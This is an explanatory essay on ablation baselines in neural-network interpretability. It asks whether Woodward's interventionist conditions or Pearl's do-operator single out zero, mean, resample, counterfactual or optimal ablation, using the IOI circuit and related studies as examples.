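# Do philosophical accounts of causation single out a correct ablation baseline?

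## What is an ablation, and why must something replace the component?

Ablation is a method for finding out what one part of a neural network contributes to the network's behaviour. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the part's output during the run, and compares the final answer with that of an undisturbed run. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, call it the simplest kind of intervention on a network, artificial or biological. Early neural network researchers switched off units at random, mostly to show that networks, like brains, get worse gradually as damage accumulates. Targeted ablations came later. In these, a researcher disables a part suspected of doing a particular job to see whether the job still gets done.

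The parts of a network pass numbers to one another, so disabling a part means replacing the number it would have produced with another. That replacement is the baseline, and researchers use at least half a dozen, including zero and the value the part produces on another input. Different baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same part, so anyone who wants to say what the part does needs a reason for picking one.

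An ablation is a causal experiment, so the philosophy of causation is a natural place to look for a reason to prefer one baseline over another. Interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed, explains causation by what would happen to one variable if someone manipulated another in the right way. Contrastive accounts hold that a causal claim includes a comparison, so its full form is "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*." Either account might single out one value to compare an activation with, or the right comparison might depend on what one wants to know.

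### Components and circuits

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms them through a series of arithmetic steps. A step's activation is the number, or list of numbers, it produces on a given input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, define a component as whatever takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation. That may be a single neuron or a whole layer. Researchers also ablate directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons' activations. So for ablation, a component is any part of the network whose activation they can overwrite.

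Most of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which are small networks of neurons that process each position separately. These components are connected through the residual stream, a running total kept at each position. The total starts as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word or part of a word. Each head or block takes the total as input and adds its output to it, so a component in an early layer can affect any component in a later one (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). The five models in that paper's main experiments are small by present standards, but each has between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, with at least 229,376 neurons inside the blocks.

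A circuit is a subset of the components, together with the connections among them, that researchers claim carries out a given task. The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a search for the circuit behind indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In this task, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Choosing the name that appears only once gives the right answer.

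Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. They measured success mainly by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the score the network gives a candidate next word before converting scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. IOI is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small, probably on a stricter criterion, since the correct name can outscore the other name and still lose to a third word.

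The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to turn the attention of the "name mover" heads away from "John". The name mover heads act at the end of the sentence and copy whatever name they attend to into the output.

### The network as a causal graph

A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, and each equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes. A neural network already has this form. The input comes from outside, and every activation follows from earlier ones by a known formula. This is why McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) can write in *The Hydra Effect* that "the compute graph is the causal graph".

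The standard way to represent an intervention in such a model is Judea Pearl's do-operation. As Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set it out, do(X = x₀) deletes the equation for X, writes the constant x₀ in its place and leaves all the other equations alone. Take a chain in which Z determines X and X determines Y. After the operation Z no longer has any influence on X, while Y responds to x₀ by the same equation as before. For a network M, an input x and a component A, the result of an ablation is

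M(x; do(A = a)),

the network's output on x when A has the value a instead of its own activation A(x), with everything downstream of A computed afresh. The effect of the ablation is the difference between this output and the ordinary output M(x). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the ablation of everything outside a circuit in the same form, with one replacement value for each activation.

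Unlike most economists and epidemiologists, the experimenter knows the causal graph exactly and can freely set any variable to any value. But the experimenter must still choose the value a. The do-operation works for every a, and its definition gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

### Why the gap needs filling

Something must replace the component because whatever receives A's activation is a function that takes it as an input, and a function has no output when an input is missing. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, make this point about the inputs of a model, such as a patient's age. A model trained on ten features is a function of ten features, so its prediction from nine is undefined. To get a prediction, one has to construct a new function that accepts any subset of the features, and many such functions agree with the original when all ten are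 present. Covert and colleagues found 26 existing methods that explain a model by removing features. Many fill the gap with a replacement, such as zeros, default values, blurred pixels or samples from various distributions. Some train a separate model without the feature, which makes the feature truly absent, but the predictions are then those of a different model. The same holds for retraining a network without one of its components, since the remaining parts could learn to do what that component did.

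Leaving a head out of a transformer still replaces its output with a value. The residual stream is a sum, so omitting the head's term is the same as adding zero. Wang and colleagues noted that zero is an arbitrary choice, because later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, which the deletion removes. The distance between zero and the average varies between models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), average activations on grammatical sentences were around 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in models of the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families. In GPT-2, the model used in the IOI work, they often differed significantly from zero.

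The same problem arises for circuits. Wang and colleagues define a circuit's output as the output of the whole network after they replace everything outside the circuit, so a circuit has no output until someone chooses the replacements.

### The baselines in use

The formulas below mostly follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). Here x is the current input, x′ is an input drawn at random from some reference set, independently of x, and E is the average over draws of x′.

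| Ablation | What replaces A(x) | Total? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | yes |
| Mean | E[A(x′)] | yes |
| Resample | A(x′) | yes |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a chosen partner of x | no |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 | no |
| Optimal | the constant a that minimises E[L(M(x′; do(A = a)), M(x′))] | yes |

The last column uses Li and Janson's definition of a total ablation, in which the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input x and so carries no information about it. Replacing the component's value with a constant is total. So is replacing it with a random draw, although the drawn value carries a lot of information about some other input. Adding Gaussian noise is not total because the original activation is still part of the sum, and counterfactual ablation is not total because the paired input usually shares most of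 its words with x.

Zero and mean ablation remove different information. On the prompt about Mary and John, the output of a name mover head reflects both that a name should come next and that the name is Mary. Zero ablation removes both facts. Mean ablation, as Wang and colleagues explain, removes only what varies across the reference set, so an average over many prompts with different names still carries the information that a name should come next. The choice of reference set therefore matters as much as the averaging. In every IOI prompt some name occurs twice, and an average over those prompts would have kept that fact, so Wang and colleagues used prompts with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues give an example: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Wang and colleagues also took a separate average for each template, to preserve grammatical information.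 Strictly speaking, their mean ablation is therefore not total, because the replacement value still carries information about which template the current prompt came from.

An average can be a value that the component never produces. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 write-up from the research group Redwood Research, prefers resample ablation partly for this reason: if the ordinary activations form a ring, say, their mean lies in the empty middle, whereas a random draw always lands on the ring. The price is noise, because the result depends on the draw, and researchers have to repeat the ablation with many draws. (Usage is loose here. Miller and colleagues and others write "resample ablation" for any activation taken from another input, including a carefully chosen one.)

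In counterfactual ablation, the researcher chooses the other input carefully. For the prompt about Mary and John, one partner ends "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023) use this swap in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Another partner ends "Alice gave a drink to", so no name occurs twice and there is no correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list such changes in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and say what each can locate. The swap picks out components that carry the identity and position of the indirect object, the Alice version picks out components that respond to the repetition of a name, and a partner with entirely new names picks out everything relevant to the task. Ablating a component whose output is the same on x and its partner will show no effect, however much the network depends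 on it.

Gaussian noise doesn't require a partner prompt. Researchers seldom add it directly to the component. Zhang and Nanda, following earlier work on factual recall, add noise with three times the embeddings' standard deviation to the embeddings of the key tokens and let it spread through the network. They then often work in reverse, restoring one component's original activation in the noisy run to see how far this recovers the right answer.

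Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson propose, replaces the component with whichever constant does the least damage on the task. In the table, L is a loss that measures how far the ablated output is from the intact one. No formula gives the best constant, so they search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They regard optimal ablation as the canonical way to measure a component's importance, based on what it means for a component to be absent.

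### A toy example

A small example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a component X has activation 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. Two later components take X as their only input. The first passes it on unchanged, so Y1 = X. The second computes its squared distance from 5, so Y2 = (X − 5)². Without ablation, Y1 is 4 or 6, and Y2 is always 1 because 4 and 6 are both one unit from 5.

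| X replaced by | Y1 becomes | Average size of the change in Y1 | Y2 becomes | Change in Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | 5 | 25 | +24 |
| 5 (mean ablation) | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a random draw from 4 and 6 (resample ablation) | 4 or 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the opposite value (counterfactual ablation) | 6 where it was 4, 4 where it was 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output of an attention head into an average part and a deviation that depends on the input, and the same split explains the numbers here. X is 5 plus a deviation of −1 or +1, and Y2 is the square of the deviation. Using the opposite value reverses the sign of the deviation, and a random draw reverses it half the time, but Y2 stays at 1 because −1 and +1 have the same square. Mean ablation sets the deviation to 0, so Y2 falls to 0. Zero ablation removes the average part too, which leaves X five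 units below its average and raises Y2 to 25.

The other two baselines add to the disagreement. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, three times that of X, would raise Y2 to 10 on average. The optimal ablation value depends on which output the loss measures. If the loss is the squared error in Y1, the best constant is 5, the same as the mean. If it is the squared error in Y2, the best constant is 4 or 6, either of which gives zero error. If it is the sum of the two errors, the best constant is about 4.29 or 5.71.

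In all four rows of the table, X has an effect on Y1, but the size of the effect differs. On Y2 the direction differs too. Zero ablation raises the output, mean ablation lowers it, and the other two leave it unchanged. The ordinary variation in X never shows up in Y2, so a researcher who wants to know how the network distinguishes inputs has good reason to report an effect of 0. But Y2 depends only on X, and a report of 0 would conceal that. The figures −1 and +24 show the dependence, though they come from values that X never takes. Is one of these numbers the correct measure of what X does?

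## How much do results depend on the baseline?

One can easily construct a network in which different baselines give different results. In trained networks, the differences range from very small to large. They have tended to be small when researchers remove a small part of a network, and largest when researchers keep a small part and replace everything else.

### Three published circuits, tested again

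In 2024 Miller and colleagues asked how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the way researchers measure it. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour, usually after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. They described an ablation method as a set of six choices, one of which is the baseline.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | whole heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or other units |
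| What to cut | a node (a component's whole output), an edge (its input to one later component) or a branch (one full path from input to output) |
| Replacement value | zero, mean, resample or noise |
| Token positions | all of them, or only some |
| Direction | damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, from 2020 to 2023, no two had made the same six choices. Six took their replacement values from another prompt, and the seventh, the IOI study, used means.

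For the IOI circuit, the score is the circuit's average logit difference as a percentage of the whole model's. At 100% the two match, and below zero the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit on average. Wang and colleagues reported 87%, using mean ablation of nodes at specified token positions. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and the median went well above 100% when they also specified token positions. That result is awkward because this version most directly tests the original hypothesis, which was about particular edges at particular positions. Ablating at every position lowered the score. Switching from mean to resample ablation also lowered it, though that difference was statistically significant only for nodes (p = 0.00001).

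Averaging also affected the score, which rose steadily with the number of prompts that went into the mean. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and averaging those gave a much higher score than dividing one average by another. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the single-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the divisor, the whole model's logit difference, is close to zero.

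The docstring circuit comes from a small attention-only model that fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions. Its discoverers had tested it with resample ablation of nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. The discoverers might therefore have trusted their circuit more if they had used mean ablation on edges, and less if they had used resample ablation on edges.

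In the third case, the model Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model gives roughly 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resample ablation of the whole model (counterfactual ablation, in the terms used above) gives 0%, because the replacement activations always come from a prompt about a player of a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation, but did much better under mean ablation. A score below chance shows that the replacements supplied information about a wrong sport as well as removing information about the right one. Miller and colleagues add that the result does not refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

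### A network with a known program

Nobody knows the true circuit for IOI, so these scores can't be checked against it. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from the input to an attention head carries many numbers, but the program uses only the ones that encode position.

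Whether that edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation method. Positional information is the same in every input, so resample ablation leaves the useful values unchanged and the circuit can do without the edge, whereas zero ablation removes those values and makes the edge necessary. Conmy and colleagues had earlier treated the zero-ablation circuit as the true one while testing three search algorithms that use resample ablation, and the algorithms failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and scored all three against the resample-ablation circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

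They concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology," because a set of prompts does not define a task until someone also specifies the ablation. In the Tracr network, the choice of ablation determines whether working out the position is part of the task. In the IOI case, zero ablation requires the circuit to also determine that a name comes next, while mean ablation does not.

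The argument is convincing for the difference between zero ablation and mean or resample ablation. It explains less well why those two gave different scores on IOI, since both remove only what varies across the reference prompts. The order of averaging doesn't change the circuit's task either.

### When researchers remove a small part

More recent comparisons are often reassuring. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and tested them with zero ablation. They concluded that circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task, but circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are not, since ablating another task's circuit does about as much harm. They then repeated the experiments with mean ablation, which replaced each activation with its average over altered versions of the task's prompts.

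In the table, necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit rather than a random set of the same size and make-up, divided by the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more points a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's. EAP-IG and RelP are methods for finding circuits.

| Circuits | Necessity: zero / mean | Specificity gap: zero / mean | Correlation of accuracy drops |
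|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 | 0.97 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 | 0.86 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 | 0.80 |

Both conclusions hold under either baseline, but some of the figures for individual models change. With zero ablation, the specificity gap for EAP-IG neuron circuits is more than twice as large in Qwen3-4B as in Llama-3.2-3B (43.5 points against 19.9). With mean ablation, it is about a third larger (44.1 against 32.2). Switching from zero to mean ablation also lowers the necessity of RelP neuron circuits from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the version trained to follow instructions.

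Other studies report similar agreement. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a test of school mathematics by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation. The standard deviations across random subsets of the questions were about 6 points, so the two results are compatible. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares counterfactual, mean and zero ablation of the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of four domains in a 32-billion-parameter model. Under every baseline, ablating a domain's own neurons did more harm than ablating another domain's. The most harmful baseline varied by domain. Zero ablation lowered performance more than mean ablation in one domain (8.5 points against 6.2) and less in another (6.2 against 8.0).

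Agreement between zero and mean ablation is weak evidence that results don't depend on the baseline when the mean is close to zero, because the two interventions are then nearly the same. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the accuracy drops under the two baselines correlated at 0.988 or more in the five model families whose means are close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often not close to zero. Some of the best-known evidence about ablation, including the IOI circuit, comes from GPT-2, where the choice of baseline matters unusually much.

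Not every study compares baselines. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) finds a difference between ordinary models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. It uses only zero ablation and acknowledges that the difference could reverse under another method.

### When researchers keep a small part

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, used mean ablation and then checked its results with zero ablation. Zeroing the circuit in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave a damage score of 16.0, against 5.6 for a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero", which supports the circuit. But when the researchers kept only one set of heads and zeroed the rest, the comparison set scored higher for faithfulness, 69.9 against the circuit's 64.0. Faithfulness was also the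 less stable measure across languages and models.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) has a more extreme example. Its circuits work when every edge outside them carries an activation from an altered prompt, which is a form of counterfactual ablation. Under mean ablation, two of its docstring circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, score 0.00, while a third, in Llama-3.2-1B, still scores 0.92. Circuits that still work under a different baseline generally keep most of the network's edges, which suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of edges ablated. This makes sense because when a researcher ablates nearly every edge, most of the circuit's input is replacement values.

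### Block ablations in MambaVision

Another kind of comparison tests whether an ablation does more damage than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence by updating a running state. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) ablated MambaVision's blocks one at a time and measured accuracy on 50,000 photographs.

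Mean ablation of a block perturbs the residual stream by the block's average output minus its actual output. For each ablation, Kousar and Zia ran a control that added the same perturbation with its channels shuffled. The control has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. If the control does as much damage as the ablation, the damage depends on how sensitive that place is to any disturbance.

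In the smallest model, with 12 blocks, mean ablation lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 points, and the controls lowered it by nearly the same amount. On average, the controls lowered accuracy by 0.016 points more than ablation did, with a 90% interval from 0.044 more to 0.016 less. For the block with the largest effect, which would rank as the most important in a standard analysis, accuracy fell by 1.13 points under ablation and 1.29 under the control.

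The same test did find differences in two image models without Mamba blocks. Ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their controls in DeiT-Small, and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. The contrast arises partly because MambaVision loses little accuracy from any single ablation, which leaves less damage to explain. Kousar and Zia also estimated the size of the part due to content relative to the damage. This ratio was 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision model, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. The control sometimes does more damage than the ablation. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4.

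Ablating all six attention blocks together reduced performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the effects of ablating each block separately. The harshest size-matched control reduced it by 7.8 points. The blocks' content clearly matters, even though removing one block at a time has little effect.

Kousar and Zia also tried resample ablation. It ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did (a rank correlation of 0.96), but did significantly more damage in seven of them and significantly less in none. Their explanation is the size of the perturbation. Suppose an activation has variance σ² across inputs, and a researcher replaces it with the average over n other inputs drawn at random. The average squared size of the change is then

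σ²(1 + 1/n).

Suppose an ablation replaces an activation with the average of n values drawn independently from the same distribution, which has variance σ². Resample ablation is the case n = 1, where the expected squared change in the activation is 2σ². As n grows, the average approaches the true mean and the expected squared change approaches σ². Resample ablation therefore changes the activation about √2 times as much as mean ablation does, measured by root-mean-square change.

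The same arithmetic may explain part of the IOI result. If larger disturbances do more damage, a circuit should score lower under resample ablation than under mean ablation, and its score should rise as more prompts go into the mean. Miller and colleagues found both effects. The formula is not exact for IOI, because the reference prompts differ systematically from the test prompts. Miller and colleagues also did not run a size-matched control.

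### Noise, defects and different quantities

Two baselines may give different results because of sampling noise, because one method fails to measure what the researcher intended, or because each correctly measures a different quantity.

Repeating a control can identify noise. With a single shuffled control, the content of Swin-T's first block appeared to be worth 1.65 points; with ten shuffles, the estimate fell to 0.32. The size of an effect can also depend on the ablation method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task, using words from one frequency range at a time, and tested whether the edges found for only one range help more on that range than on others. Under resample ablation, the advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points and significant in all five models. Under zero ablation, it was at most 1.2 points. Under mean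 ablation, it was not significant in any model, though that doesn't show it was absent. Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage is probably a product of resampling.

The evidence for that is mixed. In one mid-sized model, zero ablation left the circuits working well enough to test, and the advantage disappeared. In the three largest models, zero ablation reduced accuracy to almost nothing, leaving little to compare. In those models, the advantage under mean ablation was 4.8 to 6.9 points, larger than under resampling but too variable to be significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether resampling created the advantage or the other tests failed to detect it.

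Finding a defect requires a standard other than the scores. A size-matched control can test whether a block's score reflects what the block computes, and in MambaVision most single-block scores fail that test. They still correctly measure how much accuracy falls when the average replaces the block's output. A poorly chosen reference set is a clearer defect. When Kousar and Zia tested larger images using averages from smaller ones, a content effect of 0.23 points disappeared.

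The Tracr network is the clearest case of two baselines correctly measuring different quantities. Its program is known, and the useful part of the activation is identical on every input. Pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it, provides a practical example. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) delete a pruned head if they tested it with zero ablation and replace it with a constant if they used mean ablation. An engineer needs the result from the ablation that matches the planned pruning method.

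Most researchers who ablate a head want to know what it contributes to the network as it stands, not whether they can prune it. The difference between mean and resample ablation of nodes in the IOI circuit is too large to be noise, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether one of them is wrong. That depends on what an intervention on a component should change and what should stay the same.

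## What makes an intervention ideal, and which ablations qualify?

Interventionism starts from the idea that causes are means of control. If X causes Y, changing X in the right way would change Y. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward calls X a total cause of Y if some possible intervention on X alone would change Y, given some values of the other variables.

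Under this definition, one intervention that changes Y is enough to make X a cause of Y, even if many others leave Y unchanged. In the toy example above, X is always 4 or 6, and Y2 is the squared distance of X from 5. Exchanging 4 and 6 leaves Y2 unchanged, but setting X to 5 or 0 changes it, so X causes Y2. A researcher who used only resample ablation would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that X is not a cause of Y2.

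So if the question is only whether a component causes an output, the baselines don't conflict. An effect under any of them shows that it does, provided the ablation is a proper intervention, but the absence of an effect under one baseline doesn't rule causation out.

Woodward distinguishes total causes from direct ones. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. If the two influences cancelled exactly, changing only whether someone takes the pills would never change the risk, and the pills would not be a total cause. They would still be a direct cause, because taking them would change the risk if a separate intervention held pregnancy fixed. Millière and Buckner introduce Woodward's account to interpretability through the definition of a direct cause, which holds all other variables fixed. An ordinary ablation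 instead lets everything downstream of the component respond, so it measures a total effect.

Researchers usually want to know more than whether X causes Y. Woodward points out that anyone interested in control also wants to know which changes to X would change Y, by how much and in what circumstances. The answers to those questions do depend on the baseline.

### Four conditions on an intervention

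Some ways of changing X are useless for finding out what X causes. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings a storm. Someone who lowered the reading by lowering the pressure would get a storm, although the reading doesn't cause storms. If they instead moved the needle by hand at randomly chosen times, they would find no connection between the reading and storms.

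Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, gives four conditions that exclude the bad methods. They apply to I, whatever changes X, and always concern a particular X and Y.

| Condition | What it requires | An everyday failure |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | I alone determines X, and X's usual causes no longer influence it. | To study how income affects health, researchers give people random sums of money, but the people keep their salaries. |
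| M2 | I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. | Taking a pill makes patients expect to get better, and the expectation helps them recover even though the drug does nothing. |
| M3 | Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. | An experimenter looks up the air pressure and sets the barometer needle to match. |
| M4 | I leaves Y's other causes unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y. | A gardener testing a fertiliser dissolves it in water, so the treated plants also get more water. |

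M2 and M4 overlap, since the extra water is also a route from the gardener's action to the plants' growth. An earlier version of the conditions, in Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), also rules out any correlation between I and Y's other causes, even a coincidental one, as when the treated plants happen to stand on the sunny side of the garden. It also forbids I from changing how Y's other causes act on Y.

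Woodward accepts that these conditions can't be part of a definition of causation in non-causal terms, because they mention causes. Applying them requires knowing how I affects other variables and what else affects Y, but not whether X causes Y, so an experiment can still discover that. In a neural network, the causal graph already provides the other facts.

### An effect as a difference between two settings

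*Critical Notice* (Woodward 2003), a review of Pearl's book *Causality*, describes Pearl's approach as broadly interventionist, but Woodward and Pearl define an intervention differently. Pearl's do-operation leaves alone any equation that connects X to Y. Woodward objects that defining an intervention this way is circular if the aim is to explain what it is for X to cause Y. M1 to M4 therefore don't mention the connection between X and Y.

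They also define an effect differently. For Pearl, the causal effect of setting X to x is the distribution that Y would then have. Suppose Y = 3X + U, where U stands for everything else that influences Y. If U is 10 and an intervention sets X to 2, then Y is 16, and 10 of that has nothing to do with X. To isolate X's contribution, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the effect as a difference between two settings of X:

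Y(do(X = x), B) − Y(do(X = x′), B).

B is the background state, the values of the other causes of Y. In the example, changing X from 1 to 2 has an effect of 16 − 13 = 3, and U cancels. In a nonlinear system the difference can depend on B, so an effect is always relative to a background. If chance is involved, one natural proposal is to compare expected values.

An ablation has this form too, because an undisturbed run is the same as a run in which someone overwrites the component with the value it already has. With input x, component A and baseline a, the effect of the ablation is

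M(x; do(A = a)) − M(x; do(A = A(x))).

The definition requires two settings. The input and the network determine one, A(x), and the other is the baseline. The definition has no rule for choosing the baseline, so a reported effect is incomplete without it. Kousar and Zia note that researchers often leave the replacement value and the reference distribution implicit.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse* shows how much the second setting matters, even in a linear case. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares patching, which copies in a component's activation from a second input, with ablation by editing the network's weights. Suppose the component adds β times its activation to the output. Patching from a second input d changes the output by

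β(A(d) − A(x)),

while removing the component changes it by

−βA(x).

If β is 2 and the activation is 5 on the current input and 6 on the second input, patching raises the output by 2 and removal lowers it by 10. The paper treats these as different operations because patching changes a single run, while removal changes the parameters behind every run. On a given input, though, patching moves the activation from 5 to 6 and removal moves it from 5 to 0, so both numbers are differences of Woodward's kind and both are correct.

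### Taking the ablations through the conditions

In an ablation, X is the component's activation, Y is the network's output, and I is the instruction that overwrites the activation. The table shows how each method fares. For comparison, it includes Gaussian noise added directly to the component.

| Ablation | M1: I alone sets the activation | M2 and M4: no effect that bypasses the component | M3: no shared cause of I and the output |
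|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | passes | passes | passes |
| Mean | passes | passes | passes |
| Resample | passes | passes | passes |
| Optimal | passes | passes | passes |
| Counterfactual | passes | passes | passes for one fixed input, fails across inputs |
| Gaussian noise | fails | passes | passes |

Overwriting satisfies M1 because the replacement value no longer depends on the activations that normally determine the component's output. Adding noise fails M1 because the original activation still contributes to the result. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines call this a soft intervention, which adds an independent source of variation to X and leaves X's usual causes in place. The random sums of money in the income study are another example. Soft interventions can provide good evidence about causes, but they don't meet Woodward's conditions.

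The standard check for M2 in medicine is to give some patients a pill without the drug, which shows whether giving a pill has an effect of its own. The equivalent for ablation is to overwrite the component with its own activation. Every later step then receives the same numbers as before, so the output doesn't change. Overwriting therefore has no effect by itself, and whatever an ablation does to the output comes from the difference between a and A(x).

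M4 holds because the computation runs forwards. Overwriting a head in layer 5 doesn't change layers 1 to 4 or the other heads in layer 5. It may change components in later layers, but only through the ablated head's output. Those components are on the path from X to Y, where M4 allows changes.

M3 concerns how the researcher arrives at the value. Neither zero nor a random draw depends on the current input. A mean is a constant that the researcher calculates in advance. If the current prompt were one of 100 prompts averaged, the mean would depend slightly on it, but a separate reference set avoids this. The mean also depends on the network's weights, which affect the output by many other routes. But the weights are the same in the ablated and intact runs, so they can't cause a difference between the two.

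Optimal ablation doesn't violate M3 either, even though the researcher tries out many constants and keeps the one that does the least damage to the output. Suppose a doctor runs a pilot study, finds the dose with the fewest side effects, and then gives every patient that dose. The doctor has used information about outcomes, but no patient's condition has influenced that patient's dose.

The four conditions concern what causes I and which routes lead from I to Y, not the value that X receives. If writing 0 into a component satisfies them, so does writing 17. The conditions therefore leave open which value a researcher should use.

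Li and Janson's argument for optimal ablation illustrates the gap. They ask how well the model could have performed without the component, and they break this question into several requirements. One is that the researcher should change only the component's value and hold the rest of the model fixed, which is close to M2 and M4. Another is that the replacement value should carry no information about the input, which has much the same effect as M3. To get a single baseline, they also require the ablated model to perform as well as possible, and none of Woodward's conditions corresponds to this requirement.

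The requirement makes a large practical difference. Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating single heads and MLP blocks on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. All four methods meet the conditions, yet the damage they do differs by a factor of up to nine.

### When the baseline depends on the input

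In counterfactual ablation, the researcher derives the partner prompt from the current one, so the current prompt influences the replacement value. The current prompt also influences the output through every component the researcher doesn't ablate. M3 forbids this pattern, which resembles the case of the experimenter who sets the barometer needle after looking up the air pressure.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a network codes the correct answer as +1 if it is the first name in the prompt and −1 if it is the second. Components A and W both carry this code, but only W affects the output. The partner prompt swaps the names, which reverses the sign of A.

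| Correct answer | A after ablation | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second name | +1 | −1 | −1 |

In the ablated runs alone, A and the output have a perfect negative correlation. By Woodward's definition, a correlation between X and Y under an intervention on X shows that X causes Y. It would be false to conclude here that A causes the output, and the definition doesn't imply it, because the swaps as a group violate M3 and so are not an intervention. With resample ablation the correlation would disappear, because a random draw of A is independent of W.

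Researchers rarely analyse counterfactual ablations in that way. They compare the ablated output on each prompt with the intact output on the same prompt and average the differences. Each comparison holds the prompt fixed, so the prompt can't confound it. In the example every difference is zero, which is correct.

Counterfactual ablation on a single prompt may not satisfy M3 taken literally, because the researcher derived the partner from the prompt, so the prompt is among the causes of the replacement value. But suppose that value is 0.73, and the researcher writes it down, forgets where it came from, and types it into a second run. Every activation in the second run would be the same as in the first, so it would be odd to call only one of the runs a good test of what the component does.

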